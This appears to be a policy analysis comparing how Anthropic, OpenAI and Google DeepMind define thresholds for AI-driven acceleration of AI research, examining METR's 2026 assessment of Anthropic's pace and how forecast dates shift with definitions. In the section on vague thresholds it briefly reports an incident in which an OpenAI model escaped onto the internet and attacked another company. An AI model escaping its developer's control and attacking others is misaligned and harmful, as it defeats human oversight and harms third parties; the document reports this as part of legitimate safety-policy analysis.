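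A model reaches Google DeepMind's automation level when it can fully automate the work of any team of Google researchers focused on improving AI, at roughly comparable total cost. "Any team" probably means every such team, but it could also mean just one. The cost limit is much stricter than Anthropic's, so AI that could replace the staff at four times the price would meet Anthropic's threshold but not Google DeepMind's.

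Governments have not settled these differences. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that company frameworks were a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. None of these laws specifies how much faster AI research must become before stronger safeguards apply. California's law requires large developers to publish frameworks containing their own thresholds and to comply with those frameworks. The EU's code of practice also has companies define their own risk tiers.

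### The triggers side by side

The table below compares the frameworks on six of the seven choices that any definition has to settle. The seventh is whether humans may stay involved in the research process, and all three companies' thresholds can be met while they do.

| Trigger | What it measures | Size | Baseline | Duration | Must AI be the cause? | Is expectation enough? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
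| Anthropic, replacement | Ability to do the research staff's work | All of it, at up to 5 times the cost | Present staff | Not specified | Not relevant | No |
| Anthropic, acceleration | Pace of capability progress | Double | Expected pace without AI or fastest past pace, whichever is higher | Not specified | Plausibly, in substantial part | Yes |
| OpenAI, High | Help for each researcher | One very good engineer | Researchers in 2024 | Not specified | Yes | Only to start preparing safeguards |
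| OpenAI Critical, leading | Research ability | Superhuman | Not specified | Not specified | Not relevant | For safeguards, but not clearly for a halt |
| OpenAI Critical, lagging | Time per model generation | One fifth | 2024 | Several months | Yes | For safeguards, but not clearly for a halt |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Pace of AI progress | "Substantial" | Historical rates | Not specified | Yes | No |
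| Google DeepMind, automation | Ability to do a research team's work | All of it, at about the same cost | Present team | Not specified | Not relevant | No |

The consequences differ as much as the definitions.

| Trigger | What it calls for |
|---|---|
| Anthropic, either test | Ambitious security research, records of all critical AI development, alignment assessments, stronger testing of safeguards, and risk reports with outside review |
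| OpenAI, High | Security controls that meet the company's High standard |
| OpenAI, Critical | A halt until the company has specified Critical safeguards, and adequate safeguards during development |
| Google DeepMind, acceleration | Security at about RAND level 3, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |
| Google DeepMind, automation | Security at about RAND level 4, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

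The think tank RAND defines five levels of protection for model weights. Level 3 should stop most criminal groups, and level 4 should withstand ordinary operations by the most capable state hackers.

For High capability in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires safeguards against misalignment before it uses a model widely within the company. It lists no such safeguard for High capability in self-improvement, which is odd because internal use is where a model would affect AI research. The framework does call for a separate report on misalignment safeguards when High models can also act alone over long periods, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

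Anthropic's list is longer, but the company was already planning much of it. For example, it had launched the security research projects by April 2026. Anthropic also recommends that every developer at this threshold make a strong argument that its models are safe from theft by leading states and misuse by insiders, including the chief executive, and show that the models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by themselves. Anthropic aims to follow these recommendations but says it cannot commit to doing so alone.

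Crossing the threshold could still force Anthropic to slow down in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must delay development as needed until it can make a strong case that it has contained catastrophic risk. If it has strong evidence that every competitor that will soon have such a model has good safety measures, it must delay until its own are at least as good. Neither condition applies in an ordinary race, where several companies are close together and at least one lacks good safety measures. GovAI explains that earlier versions of the policy committed Anthropic to pausing whenever it couldn't put adequate protections in place in time.

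The outside review is a firmer requirement. If a risk report covers a model above the threshold and omits information that a reasonable outside safety researcher would consider important, Anthropic must give at least one reviewer a nearly unredacted version. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. If Anthropic decides it has not crossed the threshold, it can publish a heavily redacted report without this review, so the definition affects how much outsiders can learn.

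### One lab under three frameworks

The table follows a hypothetical lab through four stages as its AI improves. The lab's effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, which is also its fastest past pace, with chips and algorithms contributing equally. Each new generation of models took 20 weeks in 2024. Labour and chips have equal weight in research.

| Stage | Labour uplift | Pace of progress | Yearly growth in effective compute | Weeks per generation | Cost of replacing staff with AI | New triggers |
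|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.2 | 14-fold | 17 | Not yet possible | OpenAI High |
| 2 | 9 | 2 | 81-fold | 10 | Not yet possible | Anthropic acceleration, Google DeepMind acceleration |
| 3 | 25 | 3 | 729-fold | 7 | 4 times the payroll | Anthropic replacement |
| 4 | 81 | 5 | 59,000-fold | 4 | Same as the payroll | Google DeepMind automation, OpenAI Critical |

At stage 1, each researcher has the equivalent of one good engineer's help. OpenAI's framework requires the lab to improve its security at this stage. Google DeepMind's acceleration level might apply if 1.2 times the usual pace counted as "substantial", which seems doubtful. Anthropic's threshold could already apply if the lab expected to reach stage 2.

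In stage 2, the lab improves its models twice as fast as it ever did without AI. This meets Anthropic's acceleration test if further acceleration seems likely, but the lab's status under OpenAI's framework is the same as in stage 1. By stage 3, AI could do all of the research staff's work, but OpenAI's framework would not require the lab to halt unless its AI was superhuman at research. Google DeepMind's automation level doesn't apply either, because replacing the staff with AI would cost four times as much as employing them.

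OpenAI's lagging indicator applies only at stage 4, and only after several months. In four months at this pace, effective compute would grow about 39-fold. Over a full year it would grow 59,000-fold, but a lab would probably run short of chips or ideas well before then.

The order would change if the lab's AI could replace the staff at the same cost but had hardly any chips for experiments. Anthropic's replacement test and Google DeepMind's automation level would then be met while progress was barely faster than usual. The acceleration tests would not be met, and OpenAI's Critical level would depend entirely on whether the AI counted as superhuman. Forecasters who predict when a lab will cross a self-improvement threshold therefore have to say which company's threshold they mean.

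### Why the wording is flexible

In October 2024 Anthropic stopped naming its evaluations in advance, because fixed tests could miss new risks or indicate danger too early. Its experience since then supports that decision. The checkpoint of two-to-eight-hour software tasks was clear and easy to test, but passing it did not show whether a model could replace a researcher. OpenAI runs automated tests with threshold scores set in advance, then a group of its leaders makes a "holistic judgment" that accounts for flaws in the tests.

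Competition is another reason. Anthropic argues that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky, anticipates complaints about the move away from "hard commitments" but points out that the company could always revise its policy. A footnote in the 2025 version already allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a threshold without equivalent protections. OpenAI's framework has a similar provision, but it requires OpenAI to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk.

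These are better arguments for flexible safeguards than for a vague threshold. A company can admit that it has crossed a threshold and still explain why it won't stop. Anthropic's policy already requires something close to this, because its risk reports must discuss whether the company has crossed its thresholds and acknowledge when its models pose significant risks.

*OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the Critical level is too permissive and impossible to measure, since it doesn't define "generational improvement" or "several months". It proposes a more precise trigger, which would require a halt when an independent body finds that a model's METR time horizon has passed two months. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes half of the time, measured by how long they take skilled people.

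Two observers could more easily agree on whether an AI can do tasks that take people two months than on whether it is a superhuman research scientist. But testing this would require building enough tasks of that length, and a high score would not establish that research had sped up. A lab short of chips might pass the threshold with little acceleration, while a lab with excellent coding agents and plenty of chips might double its pace before reaching it. The advantage of a precise threshold is that outsiders can see when a company has crossed or changed it.

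Vague thresholds have already caused disputes outside AI research, because people can agree on what a model did and still disagree about whether it crossed the threshold. In July 2026, after an OpenAI model had escaped onto the internet and attacked another company, Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network argued that OpenAI needed to explain how its Critical cybersecurity threshold worked if this incident didn't meet it. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean…* (2026) also reported the view that meeting the threshold might require a more severe kind of vulnerability.

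The critics' demand for an independent judge is more persuasive than their demand for a single number, because an outside body could apply a flexible standard without the company's commercial interest in the answer. Anthropic thinks it would probably be best for third parties to decide which developers must make a safety case and whether that case is good enough. For now, Anthropic's chief executive and an officer it appoints to oversee the policy make the final decisions on risk reports, and its threshold applies when "we determine" that a test is met.

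OpenAI has since proposed thresholds that all developers would share. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), published on December 1, developers would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards at each level before going further. The company suggests tracking progress partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, but does not specify the levels. Perplexity would give companies a common scale for capability, but it would not show whether AI or extra chips had caused an improvement. A shared threshold for self-improvement would therefore still need a way to determine the cause.

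## A test case: did Anthropic cross its threshold in 2026?

In February 2026 Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as "very low". By November it was telling investors that it had met its threshold for dramatic acceleration. METR thought Anthropic might have met the threshold by July, although Anthropic had said it hadn't when it had much the same figures as METR's staff had seen.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
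|---|---|
| February | Anthropic publishes a risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models |
| April | Anthropic announces Claude Mythos Preview, which scores well above the company's earlier trend |
| July 8 | The present wording of the threshold takes effect |
| August 14 | Anthropic reports that AI has not yet doubled its pace, as of July 15 |
| November 2 | Anthropic tells investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold |
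| November 5 | METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before |
| November 10 | Anthropic tells investors that it has met the threshold, because of what it expects |

### Two risk reports

In the February report, Anthropic argued that neither Opus 4.6 nor any weaker Claude model was at all likely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR accepted the conclusion but not the argument. Among other weaknesses in its staff survey, Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of any public sign that the model had automated a field of research since its release. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists internal monitoring for signs of acceleration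 among the evidence that Anthropic relied on but did not publish.

This did little harm in February, since METR agreed that the risk was very low. By August, Anthropic was close enough to its threshold for small differences in wording to matter.

Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers the company's models up to July 15. One of them, Model 2, was unreleased and somewhat more capable than Claude Mythos 5, the company's best public model. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026), staff were using Model 2 heavily to write software and generate training data.

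CoBench is one of the tests Anthropic uses to judge whether AI could replace its research staff. A model has to find the root causes of technical problems that people at the company had solved in the past. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* gives scores of 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for Model 2. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace the staff would score about 85%. The company had removed the problems that Mythos Preview solved reliably, so these scores understate how often the models would solve a typical problem. Still, Model 2 scored well below 85%, and the dispute has been about the other test, which is for acceleration.

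On that test, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". It was less confident than in earlier reports because it saw early signs of acceleration and because models scored too high on its most concrete tests for those tests to measure further improvement.

Anthropic was less definite in the private version, which METR's staff read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just under 2. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section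 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

METR and Anthropic used the same estimate, so they disagreed mainly about how to describe it. Nobody can measure a company's pace to within 2%. Anthropic had a reason to lean towards "not yet", since it suspected its estimate was too high, but readers of the public version couldn't tell that the estimate was so close to the threshold.

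The threshold also covers a doubling that Anthropic expects but hasn't yet observed, which makes the August statement harder to defend. A company that puts its current pace just under a factor of 2, and sees early signs of acceleration, would have to explain why it doesn't expect to reach 2 soon. It could reasonably answer that the signs were too weak to support that expectation, but "not yet by a factor of 2" only addresses what it had observed.

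### What METR saw

Between August 12 and October 29, METR's team put in as much work at Anthropic as roughly 2.5 full-time staff would have done, and interviewed about fifteen employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave the team data on benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and the use of AI, as well as forecasts for a future model. The team also learned when each unreleased model had become available to most employees, so they could put it on the same timeline as the public models. They did not ask to try the unreleased models.

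Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The benchmark trend was only part of METR's evidence, and Anthropic redacted most of the rest. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said that publishing it could speed up other developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for Anthropic's scaling policy, wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Even the full evidence might not settle the question. METR wrote that much of what it saw had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's own researchers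 were also very uncertain.

METR depended on Anthropic in other ways. It took no payment apart from free use of Claude, which it mostly used for data analysis. Halfway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check on how it divided its computing power between capabilities and safety. One team member had discussed a job with Anthropic and turned down an offer, so a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also noted that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticized redactions. It isn't clear which way any of this would bias the result, because a finding of acceleration brings Anthropic extra obligations but may also impress investors. Mowshowitz points out that METR's team had not expected to find a substantial acceleration, which makes it less likely that they found one because they were looking for it.

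The interviews show how AI might be speeding up the work. One researcher said AI let them try far more ideas, including kinds of experiment that had not seemed worth a day or two of work before. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. According to *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a set of forum comments, two of the eleven researchers quoted by METR mentioned hiring. A third researcher favoured an explanation that Anthropic redacted, leaving only the label "non-AI factor".

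METR was confident that faster growth in training computation had not caused the acceleration. It thought factors other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, but guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration. Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the question. Ruling out faster growth in training computation doesn't rule out the explanation Tadepalli emphasized, which was extra chips for experiments.

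### How benchmark scores become a doubled pace

AECI, the index behind METR's published estimate, has to compare models that took different tests. It uses item response theory, a method that examiners use to compare students who sat different papers. In its simplest form, a model of ability θ has an expected score on a benchmark of difficulty *D* of

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(θ − D)))

where *k* measures how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. A computer finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the known scores. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a summary of Anthropic's method, describes a version with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Few scores link the internal benchmarks to the public ones, so a model's AECI can't be compared directly with its score on the public index.

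If *k* is 0.2, a model with an ability of 160 scores 88% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and 50% on one with a difficulty of 160. A successor with an ability of 165 scores 95% and 73%. The same improvement adds 23 percentage points on the harder benchmark but only 7 on the easier one, where a few badly written questions could hide it. METR warned that Anthropic's benchmarks were increasingly saturated, which makes the abilities of the newest models the hardest to estimate.

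To look for an acceleration, an analyst plots each model's score against its date and fits two straight lines that meet at a break. METR put the break at October 2025 and found that the second line was 1.9 times as steep as the first (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). dprkay puts the recent trend at about 29 points a year, which implies about 15 points a year before the break. On these figures, Anthropic made nearly two years of progress at the old pace in one year. This is the comparison its threshold requires, provided that every point on the index represents the same amount of progress.

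That last assumption matters a lot, because ability has no natural unit. If each point gained since October 2025 represented half as much progress as an earlier one, 29 points would equal about 15 earlier ones, and the acceleration would disappear. METR tried different assumptions about how the difficulty of tasks is distributed, and its estimates ranged from 1.1 to 2.9. Most of these alternatives fitted the data about equally well. The confidence interval covers only errors in each model's score, not this uncertainty.

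The date of the break and the possibility of a single jump also matter. The table gives three histories for an imaginary lab that used to gain 15 points a year. In each case, an analyst measures the average pace since October 2025.

| What happened | Points gained by October 2026 | Apparent acceleration | Points gained by October 2027 | Apparent acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The pace doubled in October 2025 | 30 | 2 | 60 | 2 |
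| The pace doubled in April 2026 | 22.5 | 1.5 | 52.5 | 1.8 |
| One model jumped 10 points in April 2026, and the pace never changed | 25 | 1.7 | 40 | 1.3 |

After one year, a one-time jump can look like a bigger acceleration than a real doubling in pace that started late. Telling the two apart requires results from later models, because the effect of a jump fades over time.

Anthropic's Mythos Preview is a candidate for such a jump, since it was far above the earlier trend in April. *Over eight months of progress in two*, a forum post about the model, recounts that Anthropic interviewed the people who had worked on it and concluded that the gains it could identify came from human research, not AI assistance. The company said it couldn't publish the details behind this conclusion.

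Until the summer, a jump followed by ordinary progress seemed to fit the evidence quite well. According to 新智元's *Anthropic自曝“私藏核武器”，Model 2比Mythos 5更强* (2026), a Chinese news report, Mythos Preview scored 158.9 on AECI and Model 2 scored 162.8. That gain of 3.9 points between April and mid-July is roughly 15 points a year, the same as the old pace. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic built Model 2 for internal research and neglected its general skills. But these scores make Anthropic's caution in August easier to understand.

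The later unreleased models made a lasting acceleration more plausible. Mowshowitz notes that one could still argue from the public models alone for a single jump at Mythos, but that the internal models no longer fit that explanation. Estimates of the speed-up have risen accordingly. Anthropic put it at 1.5 or more when it released Claude Opus 5.5 in September, the system card for a Haiku model gave about 1.7, and METR reached 1.9 by including the newest internal models.

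A jump and an acceleration could both have happened. dprkay refitted METR's graph with a jump at Mythos Preview and a steeper line after it, and found a pace 1.63 times the old one. Starting the steeper line ten weeks later, to give researchers time to learn to use the model, raised this to 1.69. dprkay suspects the pace was about 1.5 times the old one for much of 2026 and has only recently doubled. If so, a strict observer might date the doubling of Anthropic's pace to several months after October 2025, and perhaps after the August report.

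### A doubling of what?

METR's estimate falls to 1.4 when it includes models from all developers, and METR offers two possible explanations. The main analysis may understate the abilities of Anthropic's earlier models, which would mean that Anthropic's models have improved less since then than it appears. Alternatively, other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks, which would make Anthropic's models look worse by comparison than they are. In that case, 1.9 could still be right for Anthropic.

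The baseline is also a problem, because progress across the industry had already accelerated before METR's comparison period was well under way. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the public index grew almost twice as fast from April 2024 as it had over the previous two years. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train through reinforcement learning to work through problems step by step.

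*nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a comment thread that the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist opened in 2024, argues that this first acceleration was OpenAI's. Anthropic's models show no such change in 2024. Their trend steepened in late 2025 instead, by a similar factor of about 2, and the change is visible even on the public index. Each company had sped up once, at different times, and the industry's frontier had not doubled its pace twice. nostalgebraist therefore asks why Anthropic's acceleration shouldn't be explained by reasoning training, which had already sped up OpenAI's progress a year earlier.

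This is a good objection because the earlier case shows that a lab can double its pace without much help from AI. Coding agents in 2024 were too weak to explain that speedup. The objection also fits METR's view that other factors played a large role in late 2025. METR thinks AI has since become the main cause, but its reasons are redacted, and no public evidence clearly refutes nostalgebraist's account.

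One test is whether the pace keeps rising. If Anthropic were only catching up in reasoning training, its new trend should be steep but straight, as OpenAI's was. If AI is driving the acceleration and the models keep getting better at research, the trend should keep curving upwards. Successive estimates rose from 1.5 to 1.9, which points towards the second explanation, but the analysts used different sets of models, and the difference is small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate.

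### Where the readings differ

Cotra, who had not seen the unredacted assessment, concluded on November 6 that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already. Four days later, Anthropic told investors in an amended filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". By November 10, Cotra and Anthropic agreed that the threshold applied, but they did not agree on whether the doubling had happened yet.

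The table takes the conditions in the July wording one by one.

| Condition | Public evidence | What readers disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| Progress is in aggregate capabilities | METR measured tasks with clear answers | Evidence |
| The pace is double the fastest past pace without much AI | 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 | Baseline and evidence |
| The pace is double what it would be without AI | Roughly 1.7, from METR's central figures | Baseline |
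| AI is plausibly a substantial cause | About 80% of the acceleration, by METR's guess | Evidence |
| Even greater acceleration seems likely | METR found no obvious bottleneck | Evidence |
| The company observes or expects all this | Anthropic expects it | Wording |

The two comparisons with past progress give different answers. Cotra's summary of the threshold mentions only the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much. On that reading, METR's central estimate of about 2 just meets the threshold. But METR's baseline is an average over nineteen months, while the policy's baseline is the fastest stretch of at least three model generations. If Anthropic's best stretch was 10% faster than its average, an AECI ratio of 1.9 becomes 1.7. Brinsa also notes that Anthropic may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make any later pace look impressive.

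The threshold is harder to meet under the other comparison, with the pace Anthropic would expect without AI. Suppose its pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. The other 20% comes from other factors, so without AI the company would be going 1.2 times as fast as before. Doubling that requires 2.4 times the old pace, and Anthropic is only at 2. If AI's share stayed at 80%, the overall pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old one, because the other factors would also grow. Lifland and colleagues reached a similar result, estimating that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast.

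On a strict reading, then, METR's central figures don't show that Anthropic has observed the required doubling. But they are close enough that a company expecting further acceleration could think it will observe one soon. Anthropic's position in the November 10 filing is therefore consistent with its policy, and Cotra's depends on a simpler baseline. Cotra could still be right even on the strict reading, since METR would not have been surprised by a pace of 3.

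The condition on AI's role causes less trouble, because AI only has to be a plausible and substantial cause. A reader who thought AI accounted for half of the acceleration instead of 80% could still agree that the condition was met. nostalgebraist's explanation would be a reason to disagree, at least for the late-2025 acceleration.

Most of the evidence on whether further acceleration is likely is private. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from rising over the next year, but Anthropic redacted the analysis. Staff told METR that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though they saw "signs of life". Cotra leaves the condition that further acceleration is likely out of the two-part summary, but argues in much of the post that the acceleration could compound.

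Anthropic's first filing is harder to reconcile with its own policy. It was an S-1, which a company submits to American regulators before selling shares to the public and which must warn investors of risks. On November 2, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. But the threshold counts expectations, so Anthropic had already met it if it expected to double its pace soon. The wording only makes sense if Anthropic thought a doubling was possible but did not yet expect it, or was still waiting for a formal decision. Anthropic already had the data behind METR's assessment, so the change over the next eight days probably came from applying the word "expect" rather than from new measurements.

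The required safeguards are the same whether Anthropic observed the doubling or expected it, but the distinction matters to forecasters. A prediction that AI would double a lab's pace by the end of 2026 would be correct on Cotra's reading, but Anthropic's filing would not be enough to confirm it.

Anthropic also meant the threshold to come before the dangerous stage. In its August report, quoted by Mowshowitz, it calls a doubling a "potential early warning". The company is most worried about effective compute growing between a thousandfold and ten-billionfold within a year. If effective compute normally grows 9-fold a year, as in the policy's example, that would be about three to ten years of progress in one. Setting a threshold well below the dangerous level is sensible, but an early warning is of little use if the company waits for certainty before acknowledging it. METR made this kind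 of complaint about the August report, but did not dispute Anthropic's judgment that the models were safe.

### Google DeepMind's steady index

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. AI was writing most of its production code, but a human still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet…* (2026). The lab's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which Google DeepMind credited to more computing power and organizational investment.

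At the end of November Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains. This doesn't contradict the October report, which was about the pace of progress, because AI can contribute a lot to progress that isn't speeding up. For example, if ideas have become harder to find, then without AI the lab might now be improving its models at three-quarters of its old pace. AI that made progress a third faster would restore the old pace. The lab's index would rise as steadily as before, even though a quarter of its progress depended on AI. Anthropic's July baseline excludes such cases.

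The two statements are harder to reconcile for Gemini 4 Argon. If Kavukcuoglu's "recent gains" included that model's lead over the trend, the lab explained the lead differently in October and November. More computing power and AI assistance could both have contributed, since AI can help researchers use extra chips better, but then the October explanation was incomplete. Kavukcuoglu gave no figure for AI's contribution, so nobody outside the lab can tell how large a "major factor" is. The pace may also have changed between the data behind the October report and the interview, though a few weeks is a short time for a new trend to show up in an index of finished models.

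The October report does bear on the Anthropic dispute. If having AI write most of the code were enough to double a lab's pace, Google DeepMind should have sped up as well. Its index held steady, which suggests either that the kind of help AI gives matters more than the amount of code it writes, or that something particular to Anthropic, such as a late start in reasoning training, explains part of the difference. Anthropic's staff may also have had better models to work with. An assessment of Google DeepMind with the same access and baseline dates could help separate these explanations, especially if it measured how much of the lab's research AI was doing before and after each new model arrived.

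## How forecasts move when only the definition changes

Forecasters who use different definitions may also disagree about AI, so comparing their dates doesn't show how much the definitions matter. A better test is to ask the same people different questions. Katja Grace and colleagues have done this in large surveys of AI researchers since 2016, and several forecasters now give dates for more than one milestone.

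### Tasks and occupations

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace et al., 2017) surveyed researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 of the 1,634 contacted responded. Some estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would arrive, meaning that unaided machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions concern what machines could do, not whether employers would use them.

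Grace and colleagues fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached 50% after 45 years for tasks and after 122 years for occupations. This gap is odd because occupations consist of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every job. Both definitions exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as jury service, so that exclusion can't explain the gap.

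The gap persisted in later surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports on the 2023 survey, in which 774 of the 2,778 respondents answered the question about occupations.

| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

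These dates are now mainly of historical interest, since AI has advanced much faster than most respondents expected. But the wording also affected how much opinion appeared to change between surveys. From 2022 to 2023, the forecast for tasks moved 13 years earlier, while the forecast for occupations moved 48 years earlier.

Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap, but they suggest several possibilities. People may think of physical work when they imagine an occupation but not when they imagine a task. They may also assume that full automation requires employers to adopt the machines, although the question's wording rules this out. Another difference is that only the question about tasks included an instruction to assume that science would continue without major disruption. This could explain a 70-year gap only if many respondents expected disruptions lasting decades, which seems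 unlikely.

The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to say when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. Thinking about particular jobs may have reminded them of difficulties that the phrase "every task" had not. If so, the later date would be the more carefully considered one, but if they misread the question, it would deserve much less weight.

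Forecasts also differed depending on whether researchers were asked for a year or a probability. In 2016, when Grace and colleagues asked for a year, the median researcher expected a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence within 40 years. When they asked other researchers for the probability within 40 years, the median answer was 30%. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) notes that it was unclear which question gave more accurate forecasts, and that nobody had tested the difference statistically.

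That paper describes another survey, held at three AI conferences in 2018, which changed only a number in the definition. The median respondent expected AI to be able to automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do within 25 years, and 99% within 50. Unlike the forecasts for tasks and occupations, these two are consistent with each other. The last few tasks may well be the hardest, so someone could reasonably expect them to take as long as all the others. But a reader told only that "AI will do nearly all human work" wouldn't know whether to expect it in 25 years or 50.

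A 2019 survey provides a weaker test. In *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), newly recruited researchers estimated when machines would do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Their forecast gave a 50% chance of this by 2060. A smaller group, who had also taken part in 2016, answered a question about every task, similar to the original, and their forecast gave a 50% chance by 2076. The stricter definition may explain some of the difference, but the second group's forecast had moved by 14 years since 2016 although the definition hadn't changed. The sample was too small to rule out chance.

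Interviewers can also define a term so broadly that people agree while expecting different things. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. They borrowed Eth and Davidson's term ASARA, but broadened it from AI that could replace researchers to AI that could "meaningfully contribute" to building frontier models. They chose the broader wording to avoid leading the participants, which is sensible in an interview. But the coding agents of 2026 already fit this definition, so a forecast date for it isn't comparable to a date for replacing researchers.

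### Forecasters who date several milestones

Specialist AI forecasters usually define their milestones more carefully than a survey can, but they still have many to choose from. Mowshowitz lists six things that people might mean by AI "timelines", including the development of a system with particular abilities, the point when AI has taken over AI research, and the death of every human.

The table shows how far each forecaster's date moves between an earlier milestone and a later one. Cotra's and Greenblatt's forecasts come from Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026), and both predate METR's assessment of Anthropic.

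| Forecaster | Earlier milestone | Later milestone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clark, June 2026 | AI labs show a compounding speed-up: already begun | AI designs its successor by itself: about spring 2028 | 2 years |
| Cotra, spring 2026 | Parity in AI research: early 2030 | Parity in producing AI, including the hardware: mid-2032 | 2.5 years |
| Greenblatt, March 2026 | Parity in AI research: early 2031 | Parity in the whole AI supply chain and in war: late 2034 | Nearly 4 years |
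| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: 2027 | AI better than top experts at virtually everything: 35% to 65% before 2028 | Months for some authors, longer for others |

Clark gave a 60% probability by the end of 2028 rather than a median. This implies a median of spring 2028 if the chance of success is the same every month, but if Clark thinks success will become more likely as AI improves, the median is later in 2028. Greenblatt's dates span a wider range than the table shows because Greenblatt expects the automated coder sooner than parity in AI research.

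Cotra and Greenblatt disagree by about a year on when AI will reach parity in AI research, but each forecaster's dates for the two kinds of parity are more than twice that far apart. The choice of milestone therefore changes the date more than the choice of forecaster does. The gaps reflect real differences between the milestones, because an AI at parity in research might still need people to build factories, mine metals and repair machines. Greenblatt's later milestone also requires AI to matter more than people in fighting wars.

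A small change in definition can have a small effect on a forecast. Greenblatt gave a 30% chance of parity in AI research by the end of 2028, and only about four points less, 26%, for the stricter milestone of full automation, defined as the point at which firing everyone would slow progress by only about 5%. Seeing the models of early 2026 had a larger effect, raising Greenblatt's forecast for full automation from around 15% to about 26%.

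A definition can also determine which of two people seems more optimistic. In a comment on the AI Futures Project's April update, one forecaster expected the automated coder sooner than Lifland did, but expected AI that beats top experts at virtually everything to arrive later than Lifland did. The commenter would seem more optimistic to anyone who asked only about coding.

The gaps in the table are differences between medians, so they tend to overstate how long the forecaster expects to wait between milestones. Suppose the first milestone has a 60% chance of taking two years and a 40% chance of taking ten. However long that takes, the second has a 60% chance of taking one more year and a 40% chance of taking ten more. The median for the first milestone is two years. But there is only a 36% chance of reaching the second within three years, and its median is 11 years. The medians are nine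 years apart, even though the wait between the milestones will probably be just one year.

Greenblatt's forecasts show the same effect. The median dates for parity in AI research and for AI that dominates top experts are about 3.5 years apart. But if parity arrives before 2035, Greenblatt's median for the time between the two is about 1.75 years. The 3.5-year gap measures how much the forecast depends on the definition, while the 1.75-year estimate is the right one for planning for what happens after parity.

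### When a new definition looks like a change of mind

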